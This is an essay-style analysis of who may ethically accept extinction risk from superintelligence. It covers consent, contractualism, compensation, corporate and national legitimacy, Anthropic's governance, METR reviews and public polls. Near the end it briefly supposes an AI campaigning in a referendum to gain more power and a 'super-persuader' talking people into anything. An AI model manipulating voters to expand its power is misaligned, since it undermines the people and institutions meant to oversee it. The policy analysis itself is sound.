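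Roussel and colleagues argue that a halt is becoming more plausible because governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger, though they think the room for one is still limited. Their model has only two players and one decision, and they expect a halt to be harder to sustain with more countries. They also assume that pausing removes the 15% risk completely. If a pause only reduced the risk to 10%, and breaking it gave the same advantage as before, the lower threshold for *C* would rise from 1.6 to about 6. Countries therefore have much less reason to keep an agreement if they doubt that the pause will make AI safe.

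## Imposing a risk of death on people who have not agreed

Häggström imagines a passenger riding in a taxi with her two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to say no. He compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 when Häggström wrote this in August 2025. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman had asked few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström thought he might be risking.

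The example combines two objections. The jump is a terrible bet, and the passengers haven't agreed to it. A passenger with 40 years left would give up nearly five months of expected life to save five minutes, so she should refuse even if she trusts the driver completely. To isolate the second objection, suppose a clinic across the canal is about to close for good, and its treatment would give each passenger ten more years. Jumping would then add about nine and a half years to each passenger's life expectancy, but the driver would still wrong the passengers by risking their lives without asking.

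Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, where the patient decides whether to go ahead based on his own tolerance for risk and how much he values future years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the idea that "doctor knows best" gave way during the twentieth century to the idea that patients should be in charge of their own care. A surgeon who sedates a reluctant patient and operates anyway has wronged him, even if the operation gives him ten more years. Launching superintelligence would be like operating on 8.2 billion people at once, many of whom are healthy and some of whom would certainly refuse.

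As the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out, expected-value calculations make no moral distinction between exposing oneself to a danger and exposing someone else to it for the same purpose. They also ignore how a risk is spread across people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a choice between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing 100 people to a 1% chance each. The first option has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1, so minimising expected deaths means choosing the first, though many people would think it fairer to share the danger.

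People therefore have a good reason to accept a risk when its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, but that doesn't show that they have accepted it. If their agreement matters, the obvious solution is to ask them.

### Why everyone can't have a veto

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. If any chance of harm violates them, nobody may drive through a town without permission from everyone who lives there. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents and each is 99.9% likely to agree to a new road. The chance that they all agree is about one in 22,000. Among the world's 8.2 billion people, unanimity is impossible in practice even if only one person in a million would object.

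Häggström accepts that a veto for everyone would halt technological progress. But anything less exposes some people to a risk they refused. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks it wrong to call such an arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out."

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, also imposes risks on people who have not agreed to them. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* lists several obstacles to getting everyone's consent. There are too many people to ask, some of those affected don't exist yet, and nobody understands the risks well enough to explain them. For some methods, such as putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, people also have no way to opt out. The same obstacles apply to broad delegation to AI, because people who choose not to use AI would still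 be exposed to the risk of extinction.

Individual consent works for narrower delegation. A hospital can ask each patient whether an AI may order her tests without a doctor's approval, and treat those who refuse as usual. This works because the worst likely harm falls on the person who agreed. Limiting what an AI can reach therefore reduces the possible loss and can also turn a risk to everyone into one that individuals can accept or refuse.

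For superintelligence, Häggström drops the requirement of unanimity and asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. If 60% consented, about 3.3 billion people would not have consented. A vote might authorize somebody to go ahead, but those people would still need a justification for the danger they face.

The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent for imposing such a risk without asking the people exposed to it. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Häggström, three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable." Their superiors went ahead. We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, but the people who gave the order didn't know that. The good outcome doesn't justify their decision, just as a safe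 landing wouldn't justify the taxi driver's jump.

Nozick saw a difficulty with setting a limit, such as a one-in-a-million chance of death, below which nobody needs to ask. In the tradition of rights he was defending, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so it would be odd if imposing a small enough chance of death did not violate the rights of the person put at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating the right not to be endangered as one that other considerations can override, but that leaves open which considerations are strong enough.

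### Guessing what people would accept

One answer is to infer consent from how people behave. Decker believes that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since they already risk death every day for lesser pleasures. Wong calls this inference implied consent. It assumes that the two risks are comparable and that the values people apply in one part of life carry over to another. It also gives a lot of power to experts, who can work out what people have "agreed" to without consulting them.

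Those assumptions look weak here. In the earlier comparison, cycling 35 miles carried roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death. A cyclist would have to ride that far every day for 27 years to face a total risk of 1%. She could stop whenever she liked, and her riding would endanger few other people. Her choice to cycle does not seem to justify an AI company imposing a 1% risk of death all at once on her, her family and everyone else.

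Hypothetical consent depends instead on what people *would* agree to under suitable conditions. Doctors rely on something like it when a patient arrives unconscious and needs an operation. They can't ask him, but they know that nearly everyone in his position wants to live. With AI, Decker thinks people would accept the deal, while Häggström expects most of them to refuse. Unlike the unconscious patient, most of the adults concerned could be asked.

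Philosophers often idealize the conditions further by imagining people who choose the rules of a society before they know their own place in it. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever gave the best average prospects, while the philosopher John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. Suppose a launch of superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction and otherwise gives people 1,400 more years of life instead of 40. Harsanyi's choosers would accept the launch, because it raises their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,260. Rawls's rule gives less guidance, because the worst position is about equally bad either way. A failed launch would kill everyone next week, but some babies will die next week even without a launch.

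According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that such thought experiments help us judge real risks, because not knowing one's place in society is very different from not knowing whether a technology is safe. Wong also objects that if people would agree to a launch because it is fair and beneficial, then its fairness and benefits justify it, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing.

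What a reasonable person would accept also depends on who is judging. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a large fraction of the people developing AI lean towards utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being, and that their moral beliefs are far from representative of the wider population. If that's right, staff at an AI company who try to judge what a reasonable person would accept may mostly be describing what they would accept themselves.

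### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own proposal starts from a right not to be endangered by others. It allows an exception, which doesn't depend on consent, when the danger is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, other drivers endanger me, but I am also allowed to drive and endanger them. The exchange can also involve different kinds of risks and benefits. A person who never drives is endangered by traffic but benefits from ambulances and deliveries.

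This helps to answer Decker's argument that people who object on principle to endangering others are hypocrites if they drive to work. He adds that once they argue about how much risk is too much, they have accepted consequentialism, on which only outcomes matter. But a driver can reply that the people she endangers have the same freedom and benefit from the same roads. Her defence depends on the size of the risk, since it would fail if driving were a thousand times deadlier. It also depends on who bears the risk and who benefits, which a total of expected deaths doesn't show.

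An AI that runs an intensive care unit could pass Hansson's test, because the patients exposed to its mistakes would also get its better care. The test is harder to pass for an AI company that delegates its research to AI, because a farmer in Malawi is as exposed to the risk of extinction as anyone else, while other people get most of the profit and nearly all the control. The company could improve the exchange for her by guaranteeing her cheap access to any resulting medicines.

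Reciprocity is harder to provide. The farmer has no comparable risk to impose in return, and letting her impose one would be too dangerous. If 100 organisations each took an independent 1% risk of extinction, one of them would probably cause it. People can share the freedom to drive because the total danger stays bearable even when millions of them use it.

Whether a risk is "to her advantage" depends on what it is compared with. Most people might gain from launching superintelligence now compared with never having it, but gain more from a safer launch a year later. A taxi driver who takes his passengers home at twice the speed limit can't defend himself by saying that they would rather be in his taxi than walk. A test of whether an exchange is fair should compare the risk with safer ways of getting the same benefit. A developer who has skipped feasible precautions fails that test even if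 everyone gains on average.

### Complaints before and after the outcome

Contractualism, developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so a million small complaints can't together outweigh one large one. Contractualists disagree about when to consider those complaints, as Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019). Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects beforehand and discount a possible harm by how unlikely it is, while ex post contractualists look at what eventually happens to people and count the harm in full.

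The philosopher Johann Frick gives an example where this matters. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to produce only one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) scores full health as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0.

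| Vaccine | Each child's prospects beforehand | Worst outcome for any child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 (paralysed leg) |
| 2 | 9.99 | 0 (death, for about 1,000 children) |

Vaccine 2 gives every child better prospects ex ante, and a parent who cared only about her own child would choose it. But about 1,000 children will die if it is used, and each will have a stronger complaint than a child who walks with crutches. Under ex post contractualism, which compares the complaints people have once the outcome is known, vaccine 1 is therefore the right choice. Scanlon originally judged principles by their actual victims, but later adopted the ex ante view, crediting Frick.

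The same disagreement can arise over delegation. Suppose a health service with ten million patients could let an AI prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval. Faster treatment would give each patient six more months of life on average, but the AI's errors would kill one patient in 10,000, and each victim would lose 40 years. The ex ante test permits the delegation because the danger shortens each patient's expected life by only about a day and a half, far less than the six months gained, so nobody has a reason to object beforehand. The ex post test forbids it because 1,000 patients would die decades early, and no other patient would lose nearly as much if doctors stayed in charge.

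Neither test is safe to rely on alone. The ex post test would forbid much of ordinary life, since bridges and air travel also kill a few people for the convenience of many. The ex ante test permits too much. Suppose the health service picked one patient in 10,000 at random and forced them into fatal experiments, and the knowledge gained gave everyone else six more months of life. The ex ante test would permit this, because the arithmetic is the same as for the prescribing AI. Scanlon at first rejected the test for this reason.

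Rüger describes another problem with judging a plan by each person's prospects beforehand. Suppose the health service learns that its AI's fatal errors will all fall on patients with a rare gene. If it knows who they are, they can object that they face certain death, and the plan fails. If a computer crash deletes the list of names, each patient is back to a risk of one in 10,000 and the plan passes, although the same people will die. Frick accepts that a vaccine can be justifiable if finding out whom it won't protect would be very expensive. That is reasonable when the obstacle is expense, but an AI company shouldn't be able to make a dangerous system acceptable by losing track of its likely victims.

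#### When everyone dies together

The prescribing AI's errors affect patients independently, so at least one patient is almost certain to die. Extinction is different because everyone would die together. Suppose the AI has a one in 10,000 chance of killing all ten million patients and otherwise kills nobody. Each patient's prospects are unchanged, so the ex ante test still permits using the AI.

It is less clear what an ex post contractualist should say. Ex post contractualists usually count a victim's loss in full because we know there will be a victim, even if we don't know who. Here, the chance of any victims is only one in 10,000. If ex post contractualists discount the complaint by that chance, they are stricter about scattered deaths than about a catastrophe that kills everybody, which seems backwards. If they don't discount it, they must forbid anything that could conceivably kill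 someone. Because contractualists don't add up complaints, neither test gives extra weight to the number of deaths or to the end of humanity. Contractualists can use these tests to assess fairness between people, but they need something else to explain why extinction is especially bad.

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) raises the worry that a fully ex ante contractualism turns into ordinary cost-benefit analysis. That is roughly what happens when everyone has the same prospects, and the test then gives Bostrom's answer. But people's prospects differ. In the earlier example, a successful launch would give the ten-year-old and the 80-year-old 20 more years each. At a 30% risk of extinction, launching would take seven years from the child on average and give the 80-year-old nearly 12, so the 80-year-old's complaint against not launching is stronger than the child's complaint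 against launching. At a 50% risk, the child would lose 25 years on average and the 80-year-old would gain only six, so the child's complaint is stronger.

Suikkanen proposes a compromise that lets people object both to the harms they suffer and to the risks they had to live under. Everyone who lived through a reckless launch would then have a complaint, even if the launch went well. That seems right, since the taxi passengers could reasonably be furious with the driver even after a safe landing.

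### People who die waiting

Under the tests so far, only the person who wants to go ahead has to give a justification. Bostrom argues that holding back is not a neutral default, because people are already dying. If delegation would have prevented a tenth of all deaths, 6.2 million people die because of a year's delay, and they didn't consent to that delay.

A serious objection to relying on consent alone is that it can forbid every option. If anyone who fears AI can veto a launch, and anyone who needs a cure can veto a delay, neither launching nor delaying is allowed. A veto works only if some default needs nobody's permission, and consent doesn't tell us which option that is. Geoengineering researchers have run into the same difficulty. Critics say that nobody may deploy solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, without the consent of states and their citizens.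 Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, reply that consent is not absolute and can be overridden.

The usual answer is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A surgeon may not kill one healthy person to save five others with that person's organs, even though five deaths are worse than one. Similarly, a company that launches a misaligned AI would kill people, whereas a company that declines to build one leaves people to die of diseases it didn't cause. This distinction works fairly well for a company's own choices. A cancer patient has no right to demand that OpenAI hand its research to an AI, even if she hopes it will.

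It works less well when a government forbids the treatment. Suppose a dying patient wants a drug and her doctor is willing to give it to her, but an official stops them. The official is like a man who holds back a lifeguard while somebody drowns, and most people would blame that man more than a bystander who didn't help. A government that bans broad delegation can't claim that it only failed to help the sick, because it has stopped other people from trying to save them.

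The danger to everyone else can justify the ban. If the drug could harm only the patient, her consent is a strong reason to let her take it. If it might also start a deadly epidemic, her neighbours have a claim too, and she isn't entitled to a rescue that puts their lives at risk. The man on the beach would be right to stop a lifeguard who was about to drive a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers. Broad delegation to a possibly misaligned AI similarly endangers people who haven't agreed to the risk, so a government may restrict it even though people will die because of the restriction. The government has much less justification for blocking a diagnostic system that could harm only the patients who chose it.

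The neighbours' claim has limits, though. If the chance of an epidemic were one in ten billion, it would be wrong to let the patient die. One way to allow for both sides is to count a death that people cause as *k* times as bad as one they fail to prevent. The break-even rule then becomes

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *kL*)

and the cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay is divided by *k*.

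| Weight on causing death, *k* | Highest acceptable risk, if success means 1,400 years instead of 40 | Cut in risk that repays a year's delay, if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | One in 1,300 |
| 10 | 77% | One in 13,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | One in 1.3 million |

A weight of ten makes a large difference to whether a delay is worthwhile, but little difference to the choice between launching now and never launching. Most people who find a 77% risk outrageous probably don't think that killing is 1,000 times worse than letting die. They may reject Bostrom's assumptions about longer lives, or they may think that nobody is entitled to make this bet for others, however good the odds. No value of *k* can represent the second objection.

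### People nobody can compensate or ask

Everyday risks are often acceptable partly because the people harmed will be compensated. Drivers, for example, carry insurance to pay the people they injure. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why those victims should be paid, presumably because, on that view, someone whose prospects were good beforehand has no complaint if she turns out to be unlucky. This is another reason not to rely on the ex ante test alone.

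After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. If humanity survived but lost control to AI, there might be no court able to enforce people's claims, however strong. A developer could try to pay people in advance. At Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of an American's life, a 1% risk of losing 40 years is worth about $100,000. Paying that to 340 million Americans would take $34 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces in a year, and would compensate only Americans for one 1% risk. Some people would also refuse the money.

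Nearly a third of the people alive are children, who can't give informed consent. Their parents can agree to risky surgery for them, but only for the child's own good. A parent may accept a 5% risk of death for a child who will otherwise die this year, but not for a healthy seven-year-old who could wait for a safer operation, even if the surgery might let him live past 100. Most children are like the healthy seven-year-old, so Bostrom's surgery comparison is least convincing for children, who have the most years to lose.

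Future people can't consent either, and Decker points out that it makes little sense even to imagine asking them, because the choice, like climate policy, affects who will be born. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, considers a similar argument about editing genes that children inherit. He thinks appeals to the consent of future generations are confused, and that informed consent gives no reason to restrict the practice. That seems right as far as it goes, since nobody consented to being conceived.

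People can be wronged by a decision they were never asked about. If a failed launch left humanity alive under the permanent control of a hostile AI, children born a century later would have a strong complaint against whoever took the risk. If it caused extinction, there would be no later generations to complain, and an objection on behalf of people who will never exist would have to rest on the impersonal view.

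## Who has the authority to accept the risk for everyone

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, and it doesn't depend on whether the decision is correct. If a stranger takes your savings without asking and doubles them, he still had no right to invest the money. An elected government that follows every rule has the right to decide where to build a dam, even if it makes the bad decision to build on a fault line.

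Since a veto for every individual would forbid both launching and waiting, somebody has to choose for people who haven't agreed.

### Five tests of legitimacy

Legitimacy, consent, political participation and accountability are among the principles that people widely want from government, according to Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. For a decision that could endanger everyone, those principles suggest five questions:

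1. Have the people in danger authorised the decision-maker, directly or through representatives?
2. Can they, or somebody they trust, see the evidence about the risk?
3. Is the decision-maker free of interests that favour one answer?
4. Can anybody stop or remove a decision-maker who behaves recklessly?
5. Do people outside the deciding country have a say?

Accountability usually works after the event, as when voters vote out a government that caused a recession. No one would be left to do this after extinction, so the power to stop or remove the decision-maker has to exist before the AI is launched.

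A conflict of interest can distort a decision even when everyone is honest. Suppose a successful launch would be worth 20 extra years of life to the founder of an AI company, counting the money and fame, and one extra year to a young girl elsewhere. The founder has 40 years left and the girl has 70. By the break-even rule, the founder should accept a risk of up to 20/60, or 33%, and the girl no more than 1/71, or 1.4%. If the risk is 10%, the founder can sincerely believe the launch is a good bet, even though the risk is about seven times the most the girl should accept.

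Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar girl, who lives in a village in Azerbaijan, has never heard of AI, and would be exposed to the risk anyway. They argue that fairness requires giving her a matching share of the benefits if things go well, and they propose as a general principle that people should be compensated for risks imposed on them, especially where nobody could pay the victims afterwards. They calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it could give every person $40,000 a year. A gain worth 35 years of life would raise the girl's limit to the founder's 33%. Such a gain would make the bet fairer to her, but she still wouldn't have authorised anyone to make it.

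### What Anthropic's founders control

For now, AI companies make most of these decisions themselves. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes a structure meant to restrain the profit motive. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board.

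The seven co-founders hold much of the remaining power. Their joint company owns a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors, which is enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that only one of the five classes of shares was for sale to the public. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing control. Their control ends once the joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, they can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

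Founder control has an advantage for safety because investors who dislike a delay can't fire the people who ordered it. But it protects everyone else only as long as the founders judge well, and nobody outside the company chose them.

Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 for 20 November, at which $2 million is about 22,500 shares. The directors must consider the interests of the farmer in Malawi, but she can't sue them if they don't.

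Anthropic also fails the test on conflicts of interest, despite its trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. On this reading, Anthropic has told investors that it needs to delegate research to AI, which may be the most dangerous kind of delegation. Some of the investors also gain in other ways. Zinner reports that Broadcom, which supplies the company with computing equipment and offers to finance its payments, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock.

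Other companies' founders have also claimed to be acting for humanity. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and later xAI. These founders evidently didn't think a rival's good intentions were enough of a safeguard, and people outside the companies can reasonably think the same about all of them.

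### Evidence the public can't check

METR's November assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a good test of access to evidence, because the reviewers saw far more than outsiders usually do. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any findings depended on it. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers."

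That reason has some merit, since publishing a faster way to build AI could make the race more dangerous. But the evidence most useful for judging the danger is often also the most useful to a rival. METR adds that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions. Redaction was less of a problem earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the reviewers said that nothing that mattered to their conclusions had been redacted, apart from exceptions they noted.

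Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full November report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked that day to see the report in confidence by 11 December. He said his committee needed evidence to "judge the risks faced by our country and constituents."

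Byrne has the stronger argument. The danger of helping rivals is a reason not to publish the report, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from legislators who would keep it secret. They might leak it, and few of them could interpret it without help, but a committee can hire experts and restrict who reads what. If Anthropic refuses again, the elected representatives of 69 million people will have to rely on a reviewer whom the company let in and whose report it edited.

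Companies also decide what the evidence means for their own rules. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic itself had written. An outside reviewer could say that the company might have misjudged the threshold, but couldn't make it act.

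### What a national government can authorise

A national government has a better claim than a company to the authority to accept this risk, because its citizens can vote it out and its courts can restrain it. The United States has gone furthest in using that authority. According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order provided the framework for a workable system but should have been mandatory.

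The government went beyond a request almost at once, when the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. By mid-October the administration still hadn't published its framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered, whether companies could share them with foreign governments, or what probability of catastrophe, if any, officials would accept.

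The arrangement does poorly on accountability. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and the courts. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), worries that officials will use such power against companies they dislike, and thinks the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic." *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the June directive as further evidence that the country needs a more stable system of regulation. Such an order lets an official stop a launch for bad reasons as well as good ones, and the public may be unable to tell which.

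Governments also have conflicts of interest. They want the tax revenue and military power that AI could bring, and the people who advise them may also work for the companies. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) is a letter from the chair of the science committee to the minister for AI. She objects that Matt Clifford took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. She asks whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him sit out particular decisions.

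#### The European duty to decide

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter must write down criteria for acceptable "systemic risk," which includes loss of control over AI. The company must then determine whether each covered model's risk is acceptable and decide on that basis whether to go ahead.

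This is better than leaving the criteria unstated. A company that has to state them can't come to accept a risk without noticing, and the European Commission's AI Office can read and challenge them. But the company still proposes what counts as acceptable. If the AI company in the opening example decided that a 1% chance of losing control was tolerable, it would have met its duty to decide, though the AI Office could still object that the decision was unreasonable. In nuclear power, by contrast, a public body sets the standard.

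#### The other 96%

Even an excellent American law would authorise a risk only on behalf of Americans, who are about 4% of the people exposed. Adding the EU brings the share to just under 10%. A ban on foreign use of a model doesn't help people abroad, since it takes away the benefits and leaves them exposed to whatever the company does with the model at home.

People in other countries depend on their governments to speak for them, and those governments have little leverage. A British MP asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to his American counterparts about Anthropic's pause and about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development. The answer, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), describes regular engagement and says Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before deployment. It doesn't say whether anyone raised either subject.

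Countries routinely endanger their neighbours, for example by building reactors near borders or burning coal, and defenders of national decisions can cite this as precedent. But countries have also accepted duties to the people they endanger. Many European countries, for example, have agreed by treaty to notify and consult their neighbours before approving projects that could cause serious environmental harm across a border. A government that wants to permit a dangerous AI launch could at least do the same. It has much less need of foreign permission to refuse a launch, because refusing may deprive people abroad of benefits but doesn't put them in new danger from that launch.

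### An international body

No international body can currently approve or forbid the launch of an AI system. According to the same British answer, the prime minister has called for international agreement on four guardrails and will put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20. The G20's members govern most of the world's people, so a G20 agreement would do far better on inclusion than any national law, though less well on authorisation because several of those governments don't hold free elections.

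The voting rules would also matter a great deal. If each country had one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, India and China would have two of the 193 votes despite having more than a third of the world's people, and countries with less than a tenth of the world's people could form a two-thirds majority. The Security Council has the opposite problem, because any of its five permanent members can block a resolution, and they include the two countries leading the AI race. EU member states use a compromise for many of their laws, requiring support from 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. A global version would prevent a few giant countries, or many tiny ones, from accepting a risk for everyone on their own.

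An inclusive body may be too slow. Bostrom and colleagues think governments may need to agree on and impose global rules much faster than they usually negotiate and ratify treaties. They also accept that preventing a catastrophe might take intensive global surveillance. A body with that much power would need strong checks, especially because automated policing could let a regime survive without wide public support.

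An authority that accepts risk for everyone could manage with less power if its main job were to withhold permission. In Gan's comparison of ways to slow AI, a regulator enforcing limits on computing power has to observe how companies use their chips, whereas one enforcing a risk ceiling has to know how high the risk is. Inspectors from rival countries might agree on a count of chips, but they would have more trouble agreeing on whether a model's monthly risk was 0.5% or 5%.

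### Asking the public

A vote seems the most direct way to get authorisation. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, but in August 2025 he wrote that he saw neither. The subject has since become much more prominent. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was convening a briefing for his colleagues on the dangers of AI.

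The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and once it had "strong public buy-in." Roughly, the first condition concerns whether the decision is correct, and the second whether it is legitimate. Scientists could agree that a launch was safe while the public still opposed it, or the public could support a launch that scientists thought would kill them. The statement doesn't specify how large a majority is enough, who would certify the consensus or which public has to agree. A yes vote in the United States would meet the second condition on some readings, but not on others, because nearly everyone in the world would have had no vote.

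Häggström cites polls as evidence of a silent majority in the West for slowing down. These are some of the main results from 2025:

| Poll | What respondents supported or felt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the campaign group ControlAI, British adults, January | A law making developers prove that AI systems are safe before release | 87% |
| The same poll | Outlawing the development of AI that is smarter than humans | 60% |
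| Gallup, American adults, April and May | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| YouGov, American adults, June | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 43% |
| Future of Life Institute, American adults, September and October | No superhuman AI until somebody proves it safe and controllable, or no superhuman AI ever | 64% |

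Public support for caution is clear, but these polls don't measure how much risk people would accept. The 64% combines people who would welcome superhuman AI once it was safe with people who never want it. No test can meet the standard of "proven safe", so it's hard to know whether its supporters would accept a 0.1% risk. None of the questions mentions longer lives or cures. Two of the polls were for groups that campaign for restrictions. Britain and America together have about 5% of the world's people. All five results predate the public alarm of September 2026, so opinion may have changed.

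It would be better to ask people about the trade-off directly. For instance, a pollster could ask whether they would accept a 1% chance that everyone dies next year if success would probably give them ten more years of life, and then ask again at 0.1% and 10%. The answers would still be hypothetical, but they would at least be about the same choice the companies face.

#### Why a majority isn't enough

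A majority can be wrong. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a mathematical argument that large groups decide well. If each of 10,001 voters has a 51% chance of being right, and they err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if that chance falls to 49%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Real voters also see the same news and advertisements, so their mistakes aren't independent, and a vote on AI risk could easily reflect one well-funded campaign.

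An AI might campaign in a referendum on giving it more power, and the result would be worth little if the AI had helped persuade the voters. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. They argue that if such a system existed, people's agreement would no longer be enough to justify what is done to them, and suggest counting it only if those people had a capable AI adviser of their own. This is a reason to settle the important questions before such systems exist.

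A majority can also override a minority. With a risk of extinction, the majority at least exposes itself to the same danger, which makes the vote less like persecution. But the stakes differ between people, and the old often have reason to accept more risk than the young. Children can't vote, so an electorate of adults would probably accept more risk than the whole population has reason to. Requiring a two-thirds or three-quarters majority to go ahead would partly protect the people left out. It would also make a mistaken refusal more likely, but voters can correct a refusal at the next vote.

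#### Citizens' assemblies and experts

A citizens' assembly avoids some of these problems. Organisers choose members by lottery and balance the group by age, sex and region. They pay for the members to spend several weekends hearing evidence and questioning witnesses. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens to consider its abortion law before a national referendum in 2018. In 2021, organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people from around the world by lottery.

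In a world assembly of 100 people drawn by lottery, each member would represent 82 million people. If 60 members voted for a launch, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, so the world's informed opinion could be evenly split. An assembly of 1,000 would reduce the margin to three points. Whoever chose the witnesses would also have a great deal of influence, and people who weren't drawn never authorised the members to decide for them. An assembly is therefore better suited to advising a parliament or setting a referendum question than to accepting the risk by itself.

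Experts know more than most people about how likely a model is to be misaligned, which is the usual reason given for letting them decide, though many of the best-informed ones work for the AI companies. They have no special knowledge of how much a Brazilian teacher would risk for ten more years of life, or how strongly she wants humanity to continue. Two experts can agree that the risk is 5% and still disagree about whether to take it, and their expertise can't settle that disagreement.

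Experts and the public can therefore have different roles. Bostrom and colleagues point out that somebody still has to choose the right experts, listen to them and understand them. They think a leader who sees AI as a black box that scientists disagree about will probably make worse decisions than one who understands roughly how it works. This supports training legislators and giving them technical staff, but it doesn't give the staff the right to accept the risk.

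### Trinity, reactors and aircraft

The first nuclear test shows how a small group can accept a risk to everyone without any public process. The officials in charge of the Manhattan Project worked in secret, so nobody outside could examine the calculations or object. Häggström dates the physicists' report on atmospheric ignition, by Emil Konopinski and two colleagues, to 1946, the year after the test. The officials must therefore have relied on earlier versions of the analysis or on what the physicists told them.

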